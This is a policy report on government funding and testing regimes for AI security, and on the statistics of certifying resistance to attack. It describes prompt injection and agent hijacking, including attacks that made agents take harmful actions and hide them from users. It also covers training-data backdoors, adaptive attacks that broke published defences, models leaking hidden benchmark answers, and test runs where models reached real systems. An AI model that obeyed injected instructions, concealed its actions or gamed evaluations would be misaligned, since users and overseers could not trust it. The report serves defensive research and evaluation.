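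DARPA's *AI Forge*, which sets out the challenges, justifies the programme with the familiar argument that companies neglect work that brings no quick profit. This argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Companies already have a commercial reason to work on protection against an attacker who keeps trying, for example, because a bank that lets an agent read its customers' e-mail needs it too.

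#### How the forum works

AI Forge is meant to remove two obstacles that university researchers usually face when they want to attack a frontier model. Companies own the most capable models, and the computing power for serious experiments costs more than most grants allow. Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, presented the arrangement in August. A diagram in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) shows the university projects receiving credits for frontier models, computing power and realistic data. The AI companies form a scientific advisory board, government users form a second board, and a governing council under DARPA and NSF approves the projects.

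Riverside Research, a nonprofit organisation, administers the forum. GovSignals, which runs the forum's online platform, describes the procedure in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one summary of at most five pages per cycle, addressed to one challenge. The council picks the best for a Pitch Day, where the teams present their ideas. The winners negotiate a 12-month contract and demonstrate their results to the council at the end. New calls should come about every six months.

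In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including overheads but not cloud computing. An earlier notice, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, had mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. Even the $1.5 million limit is generous for university research, since a single team could receive almost as much in one year as NSF's six-university centre received in an average year.

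Two of the conditions affect what the public will get. The first asks teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so that a test laboratory or a rival university can use it. The second bars national laboratories and federally funded research centres from taking part, even as subcontractors. MITRE, which helped build GARD's tools, runs several such centres. Organisations like these tend to maintain test equipment for decades, while a university team often breaks up when its doctoral students graduate.

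#### The five challenges on robustness

The first challenge is about poisoned training data. DARPA accepts that nobody can check everything in a dataset collected from the internet, and that even a small, fixed number of manipulated files can create a backdoor. It wants training methods that limit how much any doubtful part of the data can influence the model, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even if nobody finds the files responsible. TrojAI's teams had arrived at much the same approach when they turned from detection to mitigation.

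The second concerns attackers who interact with a system over time and learn from each attempt. An AI attacker may make thousands of attempts per second. A fixed filter will probably fail eventually, so DARPA is looking for defences that recognise the pattern of probing and respond to it, for example by making each further attempt take more effort. It also wants researchers to evaluate those defences against adaptive AI attackers, which goes well beyond GARD's library of published attacks.

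In the third, an attacker has taken over one of several agents that work together. The captured agent can send the others false information, which they have no particular reason to reject. Researchers are to design communication rules that still work when some agents are untrustworthy, and ways to isolate a captured agent while the rest keep working.

The fourth challenge is continual learning. A system that keeps learning in use can adapt to new conditions within hours, but an enemy can gradually corrupt it by supplying some of the data it learns from. DARPA asks for ways to distinguish real changes in the world from faked ones, and to remove what the model learned from bad data without retraining all of it. The agency has already decided that the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks. They are close to the worst case for certification, because the certified version would be out of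 date almost as soon as the product was in use.

The fifth challenge is to create benchmarks whose results are credible enough to support "high-stakes certification and deployment decisions". DARPA wants a formal classification of attackers' actions, uniform measures of performance under adaptive attack, test suites with realistic threat models, and testbeds that turn a red team's discoveries into standard tests. For example, a skilled tester might find that an agent obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, which is useful to know about that one product. A standard test with 500 varied invitations, and rules for running them and counting the failures, would let any competent laboratory compare twenty products and get repeatable results.

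DARPA had also asked for a realistic evaluation framework seven years earlier, in GARD. Its new request means that DARPA, the main US sponsor of this research, does not believe a test good enough for high-stakes certification exists yet. GARD did not necessarily fail, since nobody in 2019 was worrying about agents that read calendars.

There is also a conflict of interest, because the companies that helped choose the challenges and that advise the forum make the models that such a benchmark would grade. Researchers can't easily do without these companies, which control access to the models. The council could reduce the problem by keeping the final test cases from the companies, as NIST did with its hidden models in TrojAI.

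#### What has happened so far

DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities to its first request for information, and the forum's website lists 129 participating institutions. In late August 2026 the site showed no active projects and no published results. The first cycle has since closed. By 23 October the forum had announced the research agenda for the second cycle, but its public page still named no award. AI Forge had by then produced an agenda and a network of universities, but no published research results.

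The agenda went from 15 challenges under three headings in the first cycle to nine under four in the second, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Robustness now has two challenges instead of five: to preserve a mission against adaptive attackers, and to keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption. Poisoned data and continual learning no longer have their own challenges.

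The benchmark challenge also no longer appears under its old name. The new fourth heading is assurance, and one of its two challenges is to "maintain defensible mission assurance over time". This could help certification, because it treats assurance as something that must be renewed as conditions change, and a one-off benchmark score can't account for those changes. It could also hurt certification, because assurance for a particular mission is an argument about one system in one setting, whereas a civilian laboratory needs a test it can apply to many products.

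DARPA revises the agenda every six months because AI changes quickly, and a five-year plan from 2021 would have missed most of what matters now. But this short cycle makes measurement harder. A team that wins a 12-month contract may see the agenda change twice before it finishes. A benchmark needs several years of use before people know whether its scores predict anything, and during that time somebody has to correct its errors and replace leaked test cases. The forum's published terms provide for a demonstration at the end of the year but don't specify who pays for maintaining the benchmark afterwards.

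### Programmes outside the United States

The UK government announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial government funding. The partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, its National Cyber Security Centre, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. Working with intelligence officers should help the academics study attacks that real adversaries use, but it also means some of the findings will probably stay secret.

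Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also gives grants. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, which is mainly about how society copes with AI. In 2025 it announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered grants of up to £200,000 and had safeguards against misuse as one of its four priorities. Only part of this money goes to adversarial research, so adding the two sums would overstate British spending on it.

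In 2022 Singapore committed S$50 million to a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and in 2024 it made the centre its national AI safety institute. The money covers research on trust in digital technology generally, including ways to share data without exposing it, so again only part of it goes to research on attacks on AI.

The European Union's GuardAI project is narrower than the American programmes and connects research with certification more directly than any of them. It started in October 2024 under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, and runs for 36 months. It covers "edge" AI, which runs on a device such as a drone or a car instead of in a distant data centre, in uses where a failure could hurt somebody. The project team, which includes the Cyprus Organisation for Standardisation, is also due to draw up a roadmap to certification.

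The standards experts first reviewed existing standards. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) covers 886 standards from five technical committees on AI, information security and testing, of which 734 were published and 152 were drafts. The team screened them by title, then by official description, and finally by discussing those that remained with the project's engineers. They kept 28 of the published standards (just under 4%) for a public reference list.

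Only two of the 28 seemed relevant enough to study in depth, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, both on assessing the robustness of neural networks. A weakness of the method is that a useful standard with an uninformative title would drop out early. The low percentage isn't surprising, because the five committees include a general one on information security, whose standards mostly have nothing to do with AI. Still, developers of AI for drones who want a recognised way to test a neural network's robustness apparently have very little to choose from.

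The GuardAI team also picked four draft standards that it hoped to influence. This may be the most useful part of the project, because researchers who find that a draft test misses an obvious attack can tell the committee before it publishes the standard, when the test is easier to correct. An American professor who finds the same flaw will probably write a paper, which the committee may not read. The project runs until the autumn of 2027, and it is not yet known whether it will change any of the drafts.

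### Which kinds of funding produce a way to measure?

The programmes that left reusable tests were those whose sponsors required them. DARPA's contract terms for GARD required a testbed "in a form usable by other organizations" and a maintained library of attacks and defences. IARPA needed new sets of models for each TrojAI competition, which remained useful afterwards. NSF gave its centre freedom over what to produce.

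Teams within GARD can be compared with one another, which helps to rule out the explanation that military sponsors simply have more money. DARPA judged the theory teams largely on publishable papers, the defence teams on their performance in the scenarios, and the testbed team on whether the testbed worked. The agency's list of GARD's public products consists almost entirely of the kind of product a testbed team makes. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, which looked for promising government initiatives in 2023, likewise singled out the testbed, toolbox and dataset.

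The papers were still useful. Every attack in GARD's testbed had already been published, very often with the help of an ordinary research grant. Without a supply of new attacks, a testbed would soon measure resistance only to those of five years ago. University grants are a good, inexpensive way to discover attacks, but they seldom produce a test that a laboratory can run next year on somebody else's product, because professors earn little credit for fixing bugs in old software.

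A government that wants its research to support certificates therefore has to fund the test separately, through people who don't build the defences, and keep funding it after the research ends. The CDAO did this for Armory, for military reasons. AI Forge's published terms meet some of these conditions by offering large sums and open licences, but its projects last one year and its rules exclude the institutions best suited to long maintenance. NIST, already a partner in the programme, could take over a good benchmark from one of the projects. Without such an arrangement, even a successful benchmark project could end as a demonstration, a paper and a repository that nobody updates.

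## What can governments provide to security researchers besides grants?

Security researchers need some things that are hard to buy with a grant: test data that no developer has seen, access to models before release, protection from lawsuits, and somewhere to report the weaknesses they find. So far the US government has done more about test data and access than about legal protection and reporting.

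### Tests with hidden data

NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, a testbed that scores models on data their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). An organisation can submit unpublished data with a task and learn how well leading models perform that task. A developer can submit a model, and NIST publishes its scores with a measure of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret.

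NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the testbed's first three tasks: controlling quantum dots, which are tiny structures that trap single electrons (641 trials); checking human genome variants (10,000 trials); and recognizing public safety events in images (3,000 trials). None of them measures resistance to attack. At launch, only one model had results. NIST hopes to expand the testbed to hundreds of tests, and a data provider could in principle contribute a set of hidden prompt injections. But NIST warns that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones, so a good AITE score would be weak evidence of how well a hospital's e-mail assistant would perform.

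#### Why the data has to be hidden

Published test questions end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, language models not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test and their correct answers, in one case copying a typo from the original. On a well-known programming test, it reproduced 96% of the problems along with the official solutions.

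When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE fell from first place to last, and its average over 20 tests dropped from 85.2 to 68.6. This correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those problems anyway, but two other models lost less than two points each.

Hiding the marking rules from a model during a test does not help if the model learned them earlier. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to do on a computer and checks their work with hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions, its answer included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden tests. Those ranges might have come from music textbooks, so a broader comparison is better evidence. During normal work, the model's output included hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task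 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases from one attempt per task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A public security test would have the same problem. A developer could train a model until it resisted all of the test's prompt injections, say 500 of them, and the model might still follow a new one.

#### How a hidden test wears out

Hidden data prevents this because the developer never has the questions. But each score reveals a little about the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a contestant with no skill at all can exploit that. Take a test with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers:

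1. The contestant submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in at random and notes the scores.
2. They throw away every sheet that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, they choose the answer that most of the remaining sheets give.

The remaining 500 or so sheets are right about 50.6% of the time. By a rough calculation, combining them raises the score on this test to about 61%, though the contestant would still get only 50% on new questions. The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers, so quadrupling the submissions about doubles the gain.

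A developer can also pass by luck if it submits enough versions of a product. Suppose a product passes a hidden test if at most 10 of 500 prompt injections succeed. A product with a true attack success rate of 3% should fail, but it has about a one in nine chance of passing. If its developer submits 20 equally weak versions and their results are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one passes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this strategy on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, where a developer could test variants privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on the site's rating scale.

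In NIST's face recognition tests, a developer may submit an algorithm only once every four months, so submitting 20 versions would take more than six years. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that this limit slows down tuning to the test data, and NIST has kept it in the tests' current version. NIST also runs the software on its own computers. If a developer's software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all that developer's tests and deletes the reports.

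AITE's road map includes no limit on repeat submissions, but NIST intends to post results for every submitted system, so a developer could not publicise one pass and hide 19 failures. Blum and Hardt propose that the organiser reveal less, releasing a new score only if a submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best and otherwise repeating the old score. The possible error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so a contestant gains very little from thousands of extra attempts.

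A test set may wear out slowly when developers don't deliberately tune their systems to it. Blum and Hardt studied 1,785 submissions from a real competition and found little tuning to the test. A security certificate that decides large sales would give developers a stronger reason to do it. The organiser will eventually need new data, which somebody has to collect and pay for. Even a new list of attacks can't replace adaptive attacks.

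### Access to models before release

In May 2026, the NIST centre then called CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The centre made its first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

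Developers often give the centre a version of a model with some or all safeguards removed. An evaluator testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon learns most from a version that doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them, but only testing with the safeguards in place shows how hard they are to get past. The centre has experience with both kinds of test, as ExecutiveGov notes, though it mainly examines models rather than the products that buyers install.

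NIST's announcement does not mention a power to delay a release, a duty to publish findings or access for independent researchers. University teams can get credits for frontier models through AI Forge, but only for projects its council approves.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August under which developers would work with the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Stanciuc reported in early August that the White House had finalised the framework (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

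Under the order, agencies use classified benchmarks to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". They then ask the developer for up to 30 days of access before selected "trusted partners" receive the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days should be enough to run an existing test, but probably not to develop one for a new kind of model. The framework also measures how well a model can attack other systems, which doesn't show how well it resists attack.

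### Can an agency work with developers and still judge them?

An agency that relies on voluntary access has a reason not to offend the companies it tests. A developer that dislikes a finding can withhold its next model, and other developers will notice. CAISI's position is particularly awkward because the commerce secretary also made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government, so the same office helps companies improve their products and assesses them.

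CAISSI also builds some of its tests with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 held-out questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. CAISSI developed it with Scale AI, which has run about 30 models on it. The government gets a test that developers have not trained on, but keeping the questions secret now depends on Scale AI as well as CAISSI.

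The agency would not judge models better by working less closely with developers. It would lose access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which give it most of what it can learn that an ordinary customer can't. It can work closely with a developer and still evaluate its models honestly if the developer can't end the access at will and outsiders can check the method. The US arrangements meet neither condition, since they are voluntary and the executive order's benchmarks are classified. The objection is therefore a good objection to these agreements, but not to cooperation in general.

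Government assessments of AI models need outside review even when they are independent of industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake, and there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres serve as assessors, that NIST publish the criteria for partners, and that the agencies keep the final decision.

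These are the same kinds of institution that AI Forge excludes. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They depend on government money rather than developers' money, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agencies whose judgement they were checking.

Outsiders also lack some basic documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House withheld key documents about the framework from the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit. The two sides had reached an agreement in September after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The need to keep a hidden test's questions secret doesn't justify withholding the rules for running it.

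### Legal protection for outside testers

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and test products as ordinary customers. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows companies to sue. If a researcher has permission to use a chatbot and finds a prompt that makes it reveal another customer's files, it is unclear whether they entered a part of the system that was closed to them or only asked a question.

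In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The ruling makes it harder to treat just breaking a website's rules as a federal crime, but the case did not involve using prompts to make an AI system open a restricted file. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

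Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes this as enforcement of existing criminal law. The order does not target good-faith testers, but it does not settle which tests are lawful.

Copyright law adds another risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covers good-faith research into software security. In October 2024 the Librarian refused a separate exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from AI companies' terms and account controls. The next regular round is due in 2027.

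AI companies' terms of service are often the most immediate problem for researchers. A company can forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards and close the account of anyone who tries. A researcher may lose access halfway through a study without a court ever considering whether the work was useful.

A safe harbour protects people who follow stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed rules on disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. To keep a company from favouring friendly researchers, a university or another independent body could help decide who qualifies.

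Governments differ in how far they have moved to protect security researchers legally. In December 2025, Portugal adopted a legal safe harbour for good-faith security research, with conditions such as reporting promptly and avoiding damage. It covers computer security in general, but it is less clear whether it covers prompts that merely persuade a model. The same month, Britain's security minister said the government was considering a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The United States refused the copyright exemption and has relied on its policy for prosecutors.

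Companies can protect researchers without waiting for a law. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 that its customers can adopt. But a company can only waive its own rights. An attack on one e-mail assistant may involve the firm that sells it, the developer of its model and the host of the mailbox, and a promise from the seller does not bind the other two.

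### Reporting a weakness

With ordinary software, a researcher normally reports a flaw to the vendor, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The entry lists the affected versions, so administrators can look up the software they run and install the fix.

This can work for AI products. In 2025, researchers showed that one e-mail with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. The flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

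Many other AI weaknesses are hard to record in the catalogue. A developer can change a hosted model without changing its public name, so the entry has no stable version to list. The flaw may also have no complete fix. The developer can train the model to reject the reported prompt, but a reworded one may still work, so nobody can be certain when to mark the flaw as fixed.

Results also vary between runs. If a prompt injection works 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the engineer needs about 150 attempts. A useful report would therefore give the prompt, the number of attempts and successes, the date, the model's settings and the tools available to the model.

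Investigators face the same difficulty after an attack. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that an incident can be hard to reproduce because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov also reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records. A hospital whose AI assistant leaked patient data, for example, might have no right to see them. Workshop participants wanted contracts to guarantee notice of incidents, audit rights and access to evidence. But the prompts and outputs that investigators need may contain patients' private information.

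Faults in the tests need reporting too. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. The red-teaming firm Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one faulty test scenario. The commentary warns that an evaluator may discover such a fault months after delivering a result, when the contract no longer gives the customer a right to hear about it. A certifier would also need to be told, because a faulty test could leave a certificate resting on bad evidence.

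NIST's roadmap, which came out of the May workshop, deals with some of this. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to handling computer security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other harmful actions. NIST also plans to:

- examine what logs should record, including changes to a model and evidence for investigators
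- study how organisations should report AI incidents and share technical evidence
- set up a community in which organisations can compare experiences and rehearse their responses
- publish voluntary principles for highly capable agents that exceed their task during training or evaluation

The agencies' October practices on control incidents already cover that last subject, and one of the ten steps is to notify the government. The roadmap sets no deadlines for the other work, and it concentrates on incidents. A researcher who finds a weakness before anyone exploits it needs a different service, with staff who can reproduce the attack, identify every affected product and decide when publication is safe.

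The cybersecurity agency CISA would be well suited to run such a service, since it has long paid for the CVE catalogue. But Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is not on the new federal task force that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, so it could not order a company to correct the failures it found.

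## Can resistance to attack be measured well enough to certify it?

A laboratory can measure how well a system resisted the attacks its testers tried, but the reader of a certificate also wants to know how well the system would resist other attacks.

To measure resistance to attack, testers fix a threat model, run attacks that stay within it, and count how many reach the attacker's goal. For agents, they report the attack success rate. For image classifiers, researchers usually report robust accuracy instead, the share of images the model still labels correctly under attack. Their threat model commonly lets the attacker shift each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that people barely notice.

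### Why a good score is only an upper bound

If a model keeps 48% accuracy under some attack, its accuracy under the best possible attack is 48% or lower. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes scores for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, under two attacks of different strength. On the same 1,000 photographs, one classifier scored 48.4% against the weaker attack and 42.4% against the stronger one. A second classifier fell only from 46.0% to 43.1%, which put it slightly ahead under the stronger attack. That 0.7-point lead could be chance, but the first classifier's six-point drop came entirely from the choice of attack. A third attack might lower both scores further.

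*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas the defender has to show that no attack works. Without a mathematical proof, the defender can only report that competent people tried hard to break the defence and failed.

### The record of broken defences

Competent researchers have often overestimated a defence because they tested it with the wrong attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine resisted an attacker with full access to the model. Seven appeared strong because they disrupted a calculation that standard attacks rely on, but they left the model's weaknesses in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks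 for these seven and broke six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

The same researchers listed five warning signs of this flaw, such as a crude attack doing better than a sophisticated one. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that it had become common to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though a defence could show none of the signs and still have the flaw. A standards committee that turns today's known failures into a checklist likewise risks approving flawed systems.

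By 2020, researchers largely accepted that they should test defences with adaptive attacks. The share of new defences whose inventors had done so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018, and then to nearly all. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to get past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, and reduced most of them to the level of an undefended or ordinary baseline model. Many of the inventors had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. All but one group of inventors acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group didn't reply.

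Neither study took a random sample, so we can't conclude that nearly all defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, although they published the result for every one they chose. Their finding is worrying for certification mainly because the defences' inventors had followed good practice. A laboratory could meet a requirement to use adaptive attacks and still run a weak test.

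### Image classifiers now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended image models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, where the attacker may shift each colour value by at most 4 steps, the most robust model labels 78.80% of ordinary images correctly and 62.12% under attack. On both datasets, the attacker can make the model mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

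This is real progress from the 47% that researchers measured in 2018, with almost the same allowance but a different attack. However, defended models are less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended models, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Progress may also have slowed, since the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

AutoAttack is the closest thing the field has to a standard test method, but it can miss weaknesses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an independent researcher's review of nine sources, reports that when AutoAttack's creators used it to retest more than 50 defended models, the scores fell in all but one case, often by more than ten points. But a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. A model that resists tiny changes to pixels may also fail against a different kind of change. In one study that Talluri reviews, 16 models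 faced nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and against the worst of these they did worse than random guessing.

### Language models and agents

Researchers who defend language models repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, generally against a fixed list of old attacks or weak automated ones. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four filters that try to recognise malicious text before the model acts on it were also tested, and the most resistant still let 71% of attacks through.

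The attackers in this study had the advantage of a great deal of computing power, and when attacking filters they could also see how confident the filter was, which a real product might not reveal. But secrecy gave one of the defences fairly little protection. That defence was designed around a secret, yet an attack that took no account of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one that did. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. They conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

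#### NIST's agent-hijacking test

In January 2025, CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced AI, published the clearest single demonstration, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous October. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich in which an agent does simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks while some of the material it reads contains an attack. The model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

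The centre then organised a red-teaming exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute to devise attacks for this particular model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed it on one random set of tasks and measured it on others, so it wasn't tailored to the tasks that produced this figure. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated settings that the testers had not used to develop them.

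Newer models have long since replaced this one, and buyers can't use the 81% figure to judge them. The comparison still matters because both figures were honest measurements of the same model. A certificate based on the older attacks would have reported 11%, but a few skilled people with a little time raised that to 81%.

#### A public competition

The largest recent set of results comes from a competition that the red-teaming firm Gray Swan ran with the British and American institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini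 2.5 Pro.

Despite the 0.5% rate, participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Buyers can use the number of scenarios with a working attack to judge whether anybody can make the agent misbehave, and the rate to judge how much work that takes.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much. But the bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants, and the 2025 NIST test shows how much difference a better attack can make. Nobody knows whether, for a given product, the extra information raises the measured rate more than mediocre attacks lower it.

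The organisers promised to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, because a fixed test soon goes out of date. They seem to have kept that promise, as Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. Reflection's own model is taking part in a related contest.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a laboratory has a fair sample of the attacks a product will face, makes 300 independent attempts, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would still fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% per attempt. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* failed attempts and no successes is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*.

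That is a weak guarantee, because a patient attacker could still almost certainly break a product that had a perfect result in the laboratory. At 1% per try, an attacker who makes 500 tries has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

To set a useful guarantee, we can work backwards from what the buyer wants. For example, a buyer might expect 1,000 attack attempts and want less than a 5% chance that any of them succeeds.

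1. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. It stays below 5% only if *p* is below about 0.0051%, or one in 19,500.
2. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is that low, the laboratory needs enough clean tests for (1 − *p*)ⁿ to fall to 0.05. That takes about 58,400 tests.

| Tries the attacker makes | Highest success rate per try that keeps the total risk below 5% | Clean tests needed |
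|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 584 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,840 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 58,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.00051% | 584,000 |

For each extra try the attacker gets, the laboratory must run about 58 more tests without a successful attack. If one attack succeeds during testing, the total required rises from 58,400 to about 92,500. The competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, produced about 21,000 attempts per model on average. At five minutes per attempt, one person would need almost three years of full-time work to make 58,400 attempts. Software is much faster but so far less effective. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

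This calculation makes the specimen certificate for the fictional Mail Assistant look worse. With 6 successful attacks in 600 attempts, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 2%, which is also the limit for a pass. At 2%, an attacker who sends 100 messages has an 87% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% at the measured 1%.

### When tries are not independent

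The calculations above assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attacks don't meet those assumptions, so even 58,400 tests without a successful attack may not support the promise.

Testers tend to reuse the same attack ideas. A laboratory might write 300 prompt injections by wording each of ten ideas in 30 ways. If all the wordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 tests provide little more information than ten would, and ten tests with no successful attacks only show that the attack success rate is below about 26%. The competition suggests that this is a practical problem. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The number of failures a laboratory found could therefore depend heavily on whether it had thought of that idea.

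Attackers also learn which attempts come close, drop the rest and read what others have published. Their success rate can then jump, as it did from 11% to 81% in the NIST test. At 81%, an attacker who tries twice will succeed at least once 96% of the time. However many tests with the old attacks the system had passed, the buyer could not have predicted this jump, because the calculation applies only to the attacks from which the laboratory drew its sample.

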